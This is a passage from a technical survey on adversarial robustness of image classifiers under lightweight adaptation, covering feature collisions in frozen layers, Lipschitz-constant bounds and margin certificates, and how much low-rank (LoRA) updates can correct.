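*Robust Feature Inference* (2023) applies a related idea after training. It splits a trained predictor into a robust component and a non-robust remainder, then prunes the less robust features. On real standard backbones, however, a linear head may not be enough. Hua and colleagues' adversarially trained linear probes scored near zero, so training found no useful cancellation of this kind. Those scores don't show whether a nonlinear head could do better, but a large matching of collisions would settle the question for every head.

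### How to find collisions in a frozen layer

Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, developed a way to calculate these limits for real layers. For each pair of images from different classes, they look for the smallest budget at which the two collide. They then choose a budget and connect every pair that collides within it.

For a linear layer g(x) = Lx + k, the answer is exact. The cheapest attack moves both images until their features equal those of the midpoint, (u + v)/2. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the smallest sufficient budget is:

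ε(u, v) = ½ ‖Vᵀ(v − u)‖₂

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the input directions to which L responds. The attacker only has to remove the part of the difference between u and v that lies in these directions. If L responds to every direction, the formula reduces to half the distance between the raw images, and the layer adds no collisions.

The formula does not depend on how strongly L stretches its inputs. Multiplying every weight by 100 would make the features 100 times as sensitive without changing which inputs collide. In the two-coordinate example, the raw inputs collide at a Euclidean budget of 1.005. Freezing a alone lowers this to 0.199. Freezing the pair (a, b) leaves it at 1.005, although the pair can stretch a perturbation by a factor of 14.1, compared with 10.0 for a alone. A layer's Lipschitz constant, which measures this stretching, is not enough on its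 own to detect a collision.

Layers with ReLUs are harder to analyze. A ReLU passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero, so it can erase a difference between two images. Suppose a layer applies a ReLU to each of two coordinates, with u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). Moving u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5) gives the output (4, 0) for both, and each move has length 5. Without the ReLUs, the two inputs would have to meet at their midpoint, 6.02 from each. The attack needs smaller changes with the ReLUs because v can keep its negative second coordinate.

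For any fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, the layer is linear, and finding the collision with the smallest perturbation budget is a convex problem that standard software solves exactly. The search by Bhagoji and colleagues starts with the pattern at the midpoint of the two images, where a collision certainly exists. It solves the convex problem for that pattern, then checks whether switching some ReLUs could lower the budget further. If so, it moves to the new pattern and repeats. It stops when no neighbouring pattern lowers the budget.

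The search always ends, but it may miss the collision that needs the smallest perturbation. The bound is still valid because every collision the search finds is real, and missing one can only make the bound weaker. An adapted version of PGD was far less effective at finding collisions, so a failed gradient attack would be poor evidence that a frozen layer has none.

### Which layers limited robustness

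Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to two-class problems from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), with Euclidean budgets from 2 to 6. Their main network has fully connected layers of 300, 200 and 2 units, with a ReLU after each of the first two. For every layer, they calculated the lowest cross-entropy loss that any head could reach on the training images, using an algorithm from *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021). When two equally common images collide, a head minimizes its loss by giving each class a probability of one half, which results in a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

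The first linear layer raised the minimum loss above that of the raw images in both standard and adversarially trained networks. It maps 784 pixels to 300 numbers, so changes along at least 484 directions don't affect its output. If the difference between two images were spread evenly over all directions, this alone would cut the collision budget to √(300/784), or about 62%, of its original value. The first ReLUs raised the minimum loss significantly further. The second linear layer added little, and the second ReLUs had a measurable effect, mainly in the standard network. Networks with layers half or a quarter as wide were less robust.

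By contrast, the linear convolutional first layer of a separate network did not raise the minimum loss at all. It applied 20 small filters across the image and produced many more outputs than there were pixels. In these results, the increase in minimum loss comes from losing dimensions, and Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that robust networks should avoid reducing the effective dimension below that of the input.

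Linear layers from standard training were the least robust, and layers from adversarial training did better, usually more so with a larger training budget. This directly supports the frozen-feature explanation, because the comparison covers every possible head and so a badly trained head cannot explain the difference. But the networks are tiny and the budgets are large. Changing each of MNIST's 784 pixels by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.88, less than half the smallest budget in these experiments. The number of collisions in a large standard backbone at commonly used budgets cannot be determined from these results.

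### Near-collisions in vision transformers

The collision search does not handle attention, so it gives no bound for the vision transformers in most adaptation experiments. The number of dimensions suggests that such a bound might exist for linear probing, because a ViT-B turns the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 pixel image into the 768 numbers that the linear classifier reads. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, point out that when inputs outnumber outputs like this, small changes to an image in some directions leave the output almost unchanged. But a cap requires images of different classes to reach the same output within the budget, and counting dimensions cannot show that they do.

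Attacks on these models come close to exact collisions. Salman and colleagues altered images imperceptibly until CLIP's output for them closely matched its output for an unrelated image. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (Shams, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of attack on a transformer that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. When each pixel could change by at most 0.02, or about 5/255, the transformer's accuracy fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6%. About three-quarters of the time, it gave the altered image the label of the image it had been made to match.

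These matches are approximate. The altered image's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to the target's features, where 1 means the same direction, and 0.34 to the image's own original features. But Shams and colleagues altered only one image in each pair, while a collision allows the attacker to alter both, so they may have underestimated how close two images' features can get.

The cap applies only when two outputs match exactly, because if they differ at all, some function can tell them apart. For example, a leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.01, where a ReLU sets them to zero. Replacing each ReLU with a leaky ReLU barely changes what a network computes, but it adds no exact collisions because a leaky ReLU never gives two different inputs the same output.

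Whole networks can be injective, meaning they give different internal representations to different inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for transformer language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, and found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. Their proof covers text, which is discrete, but not images, whose pixel values can vary continuously. For an injective frozen model, the exact bound is no stricter than the bound for the raw inputs.

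Approximate collisions do limit heads of bounded sensitivity. Suppose that a head gives each image a score, and that it must score every attacked cat at least γ and every attacked dog at most −γ. If its score can change by at most K times the distance between two feature vectors, and an attacker can bring a cat's features within a distance τ of a dog's, then the head can succeed on both only if:

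K·τ ≥ 2γ

A head with K = 10 and γ = 1 fails on at least one of the two images whenever τ is below 0.2. A more sensitive head could still separate them, but it might be hard to train and generalise badly. There is therefore a trade-off between the head's sensitivity and its robust accuracy, and the cap has no fixed value unless something limits K.

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee in the opposite direction for linear heads: an attack cannot change the label if it moves the features by less than their distance from the head's decision boundary. A head can fail this test and still be robust. In the two-coordinate example, an attacker can move the pair (a, b) by 2.84, twice its distance of 1.41 from the boundary of the head that adds them. The head is still fully robust because most of that movement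 is parallel to the boundary.

### Which lightweight methods the bound covers

The collision bound applies fully to linear probing and to any larger head on a frozen backbone. Other methods change what the backbone computes, so the collisions depend on their parameters. In the two-coordinate example, the frozen feature a limits every head to 50%, but a trainable correction of −10·x2 inside the layer, of the kind LoRA can make, turns a into x1 and removes the limit. Deep prompts also change the outputs of the blocks that contain them, and a module placed before the backbone can change its inputs.

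For these methods, the bound applies only to the layers before the first trainable part. The adapters that Hua and colleagues tested come after the feed-forward part of each block, so the bound could still apply to most of the first block. With LoRA, the first trainable matrices are in the first block's attention layer. Before them, ViT-B multiplies the colour values of each patch by a frozen matrix, adds constants and rescales the vector. With the usual patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the matrix maps 768 values to 768 numbers and loses nothing unless it is singular. The rescaling discards each vector's average and overall size, but the block also passes the original vector around the attention layer. If the patch matrix is invertible, the collision bound for LoRA is therefore the same as for the raw images, which allows 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 cats and horses. Other limits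 may still apply to LoRA, because small corrections cannot turn the later layers into an arbitrary function.

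## Lipschitz constants of frozen layers

Feature collisions limit LoRA no more tightly than they limit a classifier that sees the raw images, so a lower cap on LoRA would need another cause. The usual candidate is the sensitivity of the frozen layers. If they greatly magnify small changes to the input, a small trainable part may be unable to correct for this. Lipschitz constants measure this magnification. Researchers mostly use them to prove that a network is robust, but those who argue for a cap use them to try to prove that a network cannot be robust.

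### Definitions, the product bound and the margin certificate

The global Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between any two inputs:

Lip(f) = sup over x ≠ x′ of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

A local Lipschitz constant covers only inputs near a given x. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the constant approaches the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. An attacker cannot leave the perturbation budget, so sensitivity outside it is irrelevant. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) therefore gives a robustness guarantee that depends only on the local constant, and warns that global bounds may be pessimistic.

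With Euclidean distances, the constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the largest singular value of W, written ‖W‖₂. A ReLU has a constant of 1. When g feeds into f, the two constants multiply:

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ Lip(f) · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g) · ‖x − x′‖

Repeating this step for K linear layers with ReLUs between them gives the product bound:

Lip(network) ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂

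The attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer each add their output to their input, so each contributes a factor of 1 plus its own Lipschitz constant. ViT-B has 24 such parts. Even if each had a constant of only 1, the product would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

The margin of an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, a perturbation δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. The difference between two entries of a vector can change by at most √2 times the distance the vector moves, so the correct class stays ahead as long as:

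‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses this certificate to guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed. For example, with a margin of 10 and an L of 5, no perturbation shorter than 1.41 can succeed. Per-pixel budgets are hard to certify this way, because changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 12.2.

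### The argument from stretching

The argument for a cap has four steps:

1. The frozen early layers of a standard backbone stretch small input changes.
2. Later layers receive the stretched change.
3. A small trainable module cannot shrink this change without also losing the signal that separates the classes.
4. So attacks within the budget succeed on many images for every setting of the module, which limits robust accuracy.

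The claim about small modules resembles the doubts Yuan and colleagues raised about LoRA. But a module does not have to reproduce adversarially trained weights, because very different weights can produce the same decisions.

The certificate guarantees robustness when the Lipschitz constant is small relative to the margin. A network whose constant is too large for the guarantee may still withstand every attack, so the certificate does not support the conclusion.

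### How far features move under attack

Nern and colleagues studied the simplest case, a linear head W on a frozen representation g. They define the representation's adversarial sensitivity score, S, as the average distance that an attacker can move the features of n images:

S = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖₂

The score needs no labels, so an engineer can estimate it before training a head. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, it averages over real inputs and counts only movements within the budget.

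Their first theorem bounds the amount by which attacks raise the loss. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the choice of images:

adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ L(W) · C₁ · S + C₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

C₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the scores, and C₂ is the largest value the loss can take. For cross-entropy, C₁ is 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest row of W. In the proof, each score is the dot product of a row of W and the feature vector, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality an attack changes it by at most the row's length times the distance the features move. The loss then changes by at most C₁ times the largest change in any score. Averaging over the images gives the first term. The second term accounts for sampling error and is zero for a fixed set of images.

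The second theorem is the guarantee for linear heads that came up with near-collisions. In full, an input x of class y keeps its label if, for every allowed δ:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ min over j ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_j(x) ) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

Here f_j is the score of class j and W_j is the corresponding row of W. The right-hand side is the distance from the features to the nearest decision boundary. The proof again uses Cauchy–Schwarz to cover the worst case, in which the features move straight towards the boundary. An input that fails the condition may therefore still be robust, as in the two-coordinate example.

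Nern and colleagues tested both theorems on two robust backbones, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They trained linear heads for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene) and attacked them with 20-step PGD. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and 1/255 for the ImageNet backbone, so robust accuracy is not comparable between the two. All figures in the table except the score are percentages. The last column gives robust accuracy after full fine-tuning without adversarial training.

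| Backbone and task | Score S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition | Robust accuracy, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 13.4 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0 | 56.2 | 10.1 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 26.3 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 | 15.8 | 0.1 | 38.4 |
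| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 56.2 | 85.8 |

Every image that met the condition was robust, as the theorem requires, but many robust images did not meet it. With the CIFAR-100 backbone on CIFAR-10, the condition accounted for less than a third of the robust accuracy. The bound on the loss was looser still. With the ImageNet backbone on CIFAR-10, it allowed an increase of about 60, while the measured increase was 4.14. Across the six cases, the bound was roughly 12 to 55 times the measured increase.

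The score predicted robust accuracy well in extreme cases. On the ImageNet backbone, robust accuracy fell from 85.3% to zero as the score rose from 2.75 to 53.2. As Nern and colleagues blurred CIFAR-100 images more strongly, the CIFAR-100 backbone's score rose from 0.84 to 1.20 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%. Smaller differences in score between tasks predicted it less reliably. On the CIFAR-100 backbone, Fashion-MNIST had twice the score of CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy was 14 points higher.

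The effect of image size shows more clearly how little a failed certificate means. The ImageNet results for CIFAR-10 come from images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels. Enlarging them to only 128 by 128 lowered the score from 15.7 to 12.7 but raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57%. Only 0.2% of the images met the certificate's condition, so almost all of this robustness was uncertified.

The score also did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning, which changes the features. On Fashion-MNIST, full fine-tuning of the ImageNet backbone reduced the score from 53.2 to 9.0 and raised robust accuracy from zero to 63.5%. A high score before adaptation may be a reason to unfreeze the backbone, but it does not show how much of the backbone must be trainable, since Nern and colleagues tested no method between a linear head and full fine-tuning.

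Later work on speech models uses both sides of the second theorem's condition. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) first trains a backbone so that attacks change its hidden activations less. It then freezes the backbone and adjusts only the classifier's margins for each new task, without using attacked inputs from that task.

### Do standard layers stretch small changes?

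Nern and colleagues trained a small network to read the orientation of simple shapes. At a budget of 16/255, attacks moved its features by an average of 23.8 after standard training and 2.3 after adversarial training. The untrained network's features moved even more, by an average of 29.3, so sensitivity does not always come from learning fragile patterns in the data.

Ordinary training can also increase a network's sensitivity to its inputs. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked the largest Jacobian norm over the training inputs, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In a small ReLU network with layers of 256 units, this bound grew 63-fold during training.

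*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) found smaller local Lipschitz constants in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. But the network trained with the paper's own method had a relatively large constant on CIFAR-100 and still had the highest accuracy of all the methods on worst-case inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) found that, of two CIFAR-10 networks with similar clean accuracy, the one with a constrained Lipschitz constant took larger perturbations to fool. Small Lipschitz constants and robustness tend to go together, but not reliably enough to infer one from the other.

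A single global constant also doesn't show how sensitivity differs between inputs. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) estimated local constants for a standard network and for one trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. As the regions around the test points shrank, the estimates varied more from point to point. A few very sensitive inputs can therefore determine the global constant while contributing little to the error rate.

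Product bounds are much weaker evidence of stretching than these measurements. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so a quoted constant for a large network is usually a bound or an estimate. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) shows that the product overestimates the constant even for the absolute value function. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The true constant is 1, but the product bound is 2 because it allows for both ReLUs being active at once, which never happens.

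Such errors multiply with depth. For ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that the product bound exceeded their lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. The true Lipschitz constant is probably much closer to the lower bound. In a two-dimensional toy problem, where they could check a million points, the largest Jacobian norm was 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 from the training points and a product bound of 389. For ResNet18, they also searched mixtures of the 1,000 most sensitive ImageNet images, and the Jacobian norms rose by less than a factor of two.

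Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how this affects certificates. In a small network with standard training, the median certified perturbation had length 0.012, while the median successful attack they found had length 0.97, about 80 times as long. Replacing the product-type bound with an estimate of the true global constant would shrink this gap by a factor of about 40. Even with an estimated local constant, a gap of a factor of 1.8 remained, and it grew to more than 2.4 after adversarial training. Some of the robustness from adversarial training evidently does not show up in Lipschitz constants, even local ones.

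Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, get a tighter bound by leaving out ReLU units that stay inactive near a given input, which typically improves on the global constant by a factor of two or three. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) argues that training can also tighten the product bound itself. Tsuzuku and colleagues' training method reduced the factor of 40 to 1.4. Standard backbones have had no such training, so a huge product of their weight norms is uninformative.

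### Rescaling and direction

If a backbone stretches small changes by a factor of 1,000 and stretches the differences between classes by the same factor, its robustness is unchanged. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out that dividing all of a whole network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of at most 1, the same decisions and the same robustness. They also trained a network with a constant of at most 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so a classifier with a small constant can still have complex decision boundaries.

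The same goes for a single frozen layer. Multiplying its output by 100 does not change which inputs collide, and the next layer can compensate by dividing its weights by 100. A frozen layer's Lipschitz constant therefore cannot determine a cap by itself. The useful comparison is between how far the attack moves the features and how far apart the classes are in those features.

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained 16-layer networks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and attacked them with perturbations of length 0.5. Penalizing the weights' spectral norms gave a robust accuracy of 20.4%, no better than the 21.0% with ordinary weight decay. Their own method, which penalizes the Lipschitz constant relative to the margin, reached 55.1% but lowered clean accuracy by about two points. They attribute the difference partly to batch normalization layers, which rescale the features and so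 cancel the effect of the penalty on the weights.

A frozen layer's effect on sensitivity depends on which directions it stretches as well as how much it stretches them. Suppose a frozen layer multiplies one coordinate by 100 and leaves another unchanged, and the next layer outputs only the unchanged coordinate. The product of their Lipschitz constants gives a bound of 100, but the true constant of the two layers together is 1. If the second layer originally added the coordinates, a rank-one correction could remove the stretched coordinate from the sum. A small module can therefore eliminate a large sensitivity, provided that the class signal is also present in directions that the frozen layer stretches less. This example does not show how many stretched directions a real low-rank update could handle.

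*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep network with batch normalisation can have a Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially with depth, even if no weight matrix stretches anything. This is an extreme case of stretching that depends on direction. The proof compares a low-rank input matrix with a copy altered very slightly to give it full rank. The normalisation steps amplify the tiny new component layer by layer.

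They predicted that noise which adds new directions to an image would do more damage than equally strong noise within its existing directions, and confirmed this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one example, noise that visibly made a 5 look more like an 8 left the classification unchanged, while barely noticeable pixel noise changed it. This supports the claim that some small changes grow as they pass through the layers, but the theorem does not transfer directly to a frozen classifier because it concerns normalisation that depends on the current batch. Deployed networks typically use stored statistics, which make the normalisation step linear.

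Classes are also widely separated in the raw images, as the CIFAR-10 cats and horses showed, which makes it harder to claim that a module must lose the class signal. Huster and colleagues report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images differ from the nearest image of another class by at least 0.392 in some pixel value. For images separated this far, they construct a function with a Lipschitz constant of 5.1 that resists every attack up to 0.196. The function would probably generalise poorly, since it relies on distances to stored examples. But it shows that the data allow both robustness and class information, so any conflict between them must come from how the frozen layers combine the inputs or from the limits of the module.

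### Attention has no finite global constant

The product bound cannot be used for ordinary transformers. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors, with weights that depend on the dot products between them. If a vector is zero, the average that replaces it weights all the vectors equally. Moving that vector slightly away from zero changes the weights, and they change faster when the other vectors are more spread out. Because the vectors can be arbitrarily far apart, the layer's output can change arbitrarily fast.

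An infinite global Lipschitz constant does not imply unlimited vulnerability or a low cap on robust accuracy. Kim and colleagues note that the constant is finite on any bounded set of inputs, and pixel values are bounded. ViT-B also rescales the vectors to a standard size before each attention layer. Robust transformers use the same kind of attention as standard ones, and the adversarially trained ViT-B in Hua and colleagues' experiments still supported robust accuracy above 50% on CIFAR-10.

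Finite bounds exist for attention on bounded inputs, but they are large. The bound in *SpecFormer* (2024) contains the factor N(N + 1), where N is the number of vectors. For the 196 patches of a ViT-B image, this factor is 38,612, and the bound also depends on the weights and the size of the inputs. Khromov and Singh therefore reported only lower bounds from local measurements for their ImageNet transformer.

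### What a real lower bound on error would require

An upper bound on stretching limits how far an attack can move the features. A cap needs the reverse: proof that attacks can bring images of different classes close together. The near-collision argument already has this form, and it also gives a limit on the loss. Let τ again be the smallest distance that an attacker can leave between the features of a cat and a dog, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of the rest of the network, measured on the cat score minus the dog score. The average cross-entropy loss on the pair is then at least:

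ln( 1 + e^(−Kτ/2) )

For an exact collision, τ is zero and the minimum loss is ln 2, or 0.69, as before. The minimum is 0.64 when Kτ is 0.2 and 0.007 when Kτ is 10. For a whole test set, one can add up these minimum losses over a matching of cats and dogs, as with exact collisions. The rescaling objection doesn't apply to this bound, because multiplying the features by 100 makes τ 100 times larger but allows K to be 100 times smaller, so Kτ can stay the same.

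As before, this limits robust accuracy only for exact collisions, or if a correct answer must also have a minimum margin. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives a limit on error that holds for any classifier, and Bhagoji and colleagues derive one on cross-entropy loss. A cap for lightweight adaptation must also hold for every setting that the method allows.

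A general result is hardest to prove for LoRA and other methods that train parameters inside the backbone. Their corrections change the features, so a τ measured on the original backbone may no longer hold after training. LoRA also limits the rank of its correction BA but not its size, so K has no bound fixed in advance. A proof would have to show that many pairs remain close for every correction of the given rank, or assume a maximum size for the correction, in which case the result would depend on that assumption as well as on the frozen weights.

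## Rank: what a low-rank update can and cannot correct

A rank-one update was enough to correct a frozen layer that stretched a single coordinate by a factor of 100, but real layers have hundreds of directions. A classical theorem gives exactly how many of these a low-rank update can shrink.

### The Eckart–Young bound

Every n by n matrix W is a sum of n separate stretches:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

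The input directions v₁ to vₙ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the output directions u₁ to uₙ. W maps each vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, where σᵢ is the corresponding singular value. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest, so the spectral norm ‖W‖₂ equals σ₁.

According to the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest matrix to W with rank at most r consists of the first r terms of this sum, and its distance from W in spectral norm is σᵣ₊₁. Adding an update Δ is the same as subtracting −Δ, which has the same rank. The theorem therefore also gives the smallest norm that an update of rank at most r can reach:

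min over rank(Δ) ≤ r of ‖W + Δ‖₂ = σᵣ₊₁

Subtracting the first r terms achieves this. No other update does better, because v₁ to vᵣ₊₁ span r + 1 dimensions and Δ has rank at most r, so Δx = 0 for some unit vector x in that span. W stretches every vector in the span by a factor of at least σᵣ₊₁, and the update does not change Wx.

An 8 by 8 diagonal matrix with four entries of 10 followed by four entries of 1 has those eight numbers as its singular values. A rank-2 update can shrink two of the entries of 10, but the other two keep the spectral norm at σ₃ = 10. A rank-3 update still leaves one entry of 10, so the norm does not change. A rank-4 update can subtract 9 from each of the first four entries, which lowers the norm to σ₅ = 1. Subtracting 10 would give the same norm but erase those four coordinates, along with any information they carry about the class.

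The bound applies to the norm of one matrix, and that norm does not determine robust accuracy. If a frozen layer has 17 large singular values, then after a rank-16 update the layer must still stretch its input by a large factor in at least one direction. This harms the classifier only if an attack can change the layer's input along that direction and the later layers respond to the change.

### Several adapted layers

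Later layers may have their own updates. Suppose a second layer, whose frozen weights are the identity matrix, follows the diagonal matrix, and each layer can have a rank-2 update. The first update subtracts 9 from the first two entries of the diagonal matrix, leaving (1, 1, 10, 10, 1, 1, 1, 1). The second subtracts 0.9 from the third and fourth diagonal entries of the identity, leaving (1, 1, 0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Together, the layers multiply every coordinate by 1, so the two rank-2 updates remove all four stretches. A single layer would need a rank-4 update to do this.

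Multiplying out the two layers shows how far this trade between rank and depth can go:

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁)

Each of the last two terms has rank at most r, so the total change has rank at most 2r. In a chain of L linear layers, it has rank at most rL. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove that a chain can get as close to a target matrix as this bound permits. Let E be the difference between the target and the product of the frozen matrices. With updates of rank r, the smallest possible distance between the chain's product and the target is the (rL + 1)-th largest singular value of E. The proof requires the frozen matrices, and some of the intermediate products, to be invertible. In the example, the target is the identity, E has four singular values of 9 and four of 0, and rL is 4, so the remaining error is zero.

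Low-rank updates to individual layers can combine into a higher-rank change to the whole network. In a linear chain with one layer for each of ViT-B's 12 blocks, rank-16 updates could together change up to 192 of 768 directions, and rank-32 updates up to 384. The real network is not linear, so these figures are only a rough guide to the combined effect of its updates.

### The rank that can reproduce any target

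Zeng and Lee extend the result to networks with ReLUs. They ask what LoRA rank is enough to make a frozen network match any given target network on every input in a bounded set. For fully connected networks, their construction divides the frozen layers into groups, one for each layer of the target. In each group, large biases keep the ReLUs in every layer but the last active for all allowed inputs. The group then behaves like a linear chain followed by one ReLU layer, so the result for linear chains gives the rank it needs.

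If each group has M layers, the sufficient rank is the rank of the difference between the target's matrix and the group's frozen product, divided by M and rounded up. The group with the largest such difference sets the requirement. In the worst case the difference has full rank, and the condition becomes:

R ≥ (width of the frozen network) × (depth of the target) / (depth of the frozen network)

The weight matrices must be square and satisfy the invertibility conditions, and the biases must be trainable. Frozen and target weights drawn at random from continuous distributions meet the invertibility conditions with probability 1.

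For a frozen network of width 768 and a target of the same depth, this formula gives a rank of 768, which is no restriction. Rank 16 would be enough only if the frozen network were 48 times as deep as the target, and rank 32 only if it were 24 times as deep. With 12 frozen layers, even a single-layer target would need rank 64.

Transformers need a lower rank because attention multiplies some weight matrices together. For example, the attention weights depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. LoRA can update both, so each update has to supply only half the rank of the total change, as in the two-layer chain. Zeng and Lee show that a rank of half the embedding size is enough to match any target transformer of the same size. This result again assumes trainable biases and square, invertible matrices. It also assumes no skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

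The vectors in ViT-B have 768 entries, so the sufficient rank is 384, which is 24 times the rank of 16 that Hua and colleagues used. *Elytra* (2025) also uses rank 16 on ViT-B and Swin-B, for LoRA corrections trained on attacked images as a security patch for an already fine-tuned classifier. At rank 384, the two thin matrices for a 768 by 768 layer contain 589,824 numbers, as many as the layer itself, so LoRA no longer saves any parameters at the rank where the guarantee starts.

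Even the figure of 384 does not strictly apply to ViT-B, because the network has skip connections, each attention head uses rectangular 64 by 768 matrices, and the feed-forward parts expand vectors to 3,072 entries before compressing them. The theorem shows that low-rank updates are not weak in principle, but it does not give engineers a number they could use to choose a rank.

### Why a lower rank may be enough

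A rank of 384 is sufficient for every possible target, including networks unrelated to the frozen one, but a lower rank may be enough for a particular target. If a robust target differs from the frozen network by a change of rank 20 in each relevant product, rank 10 is enough under the same conditions. Adversarial fine-tuning has no fixed target, since any network that gives the right labels under attack will do. Some of these networks may be much closer to the frozen one than the network that full fine-tuning finds.

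The construction also uses more rank than necessary, because it makes each group of frozen layers reproduce one layer of the target, whereas training can use any updates that give the right final output. When Zeng and Lee trained LoRA by gradient descent at small ranks, it approximated the target more closely than their construction did. The threshold therefore cannot be the rank below which approximation fails.

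Rank 16 has also done fairly well in adversarial fine-tuning. Starting from a standard ViT-B, Hua and colleagues' LoRA came within three points of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, with a twenty-fourth of the sufficient rank. It reached 47.68% robust accuracy under PGD-10, so if low rank imposes a cap there, the cap is at least that high by that measure.

Higher ranks can help even when a lower rank could represent the solution. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) studies spurious local minima, settings where every small change makes the loss worse even though a much better setting exists. Under its assumptions, LoRA has no such minima if its rank exceeds the rank of the target update by a large enough factor, which depends on the data. Most of the paper's bounds give sufficient ranks, and it leaves open how far these are from the necessary ranks. So if robust accuracy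 rises with rank, the lower rank may have capped it, or may only have been harder to train.

More rank also gives training more to estimate. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* bounds the expected amount by which the learned update's loss exceeds the best loss. In *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), this bound is a constant times:

r · d · log(n) / n

Here r is the rank, d is the width of the matrix and n is the number of training examples. Going from rank 16 to rank 384 multiplies the bound by 24. The paper also states a lower bound of order rd/n, but this is convincing only when r matches the rank of the true update, because a learner allowed a higher rank could still fit a lower-rank update. Neither bound covers attacked inputs, but they suggest that on a small dataset such as Caltech256, raising the rank could let LoRA represent more updates and still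 lower its robust accuracy on new images.

### How many directions do attacks use?

A low-rank correction would be a natural remedy if attacks always pushed the network in the same few directions. For a single input, the number of directions is indeed small. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, show this by treating the network as linear near the input. Let m be the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and let w be the gradient of the runner-up's score minus the gradient of the correct class's score. An attack δ succeeds once wᵀδ reaches m, and the shortest such attack in Euclidean distance is:

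δ = (m / ‖w‖₂²) · w

The vector w is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, which has one row per class, so w lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, that is at most ten dimensions out of 150,528.

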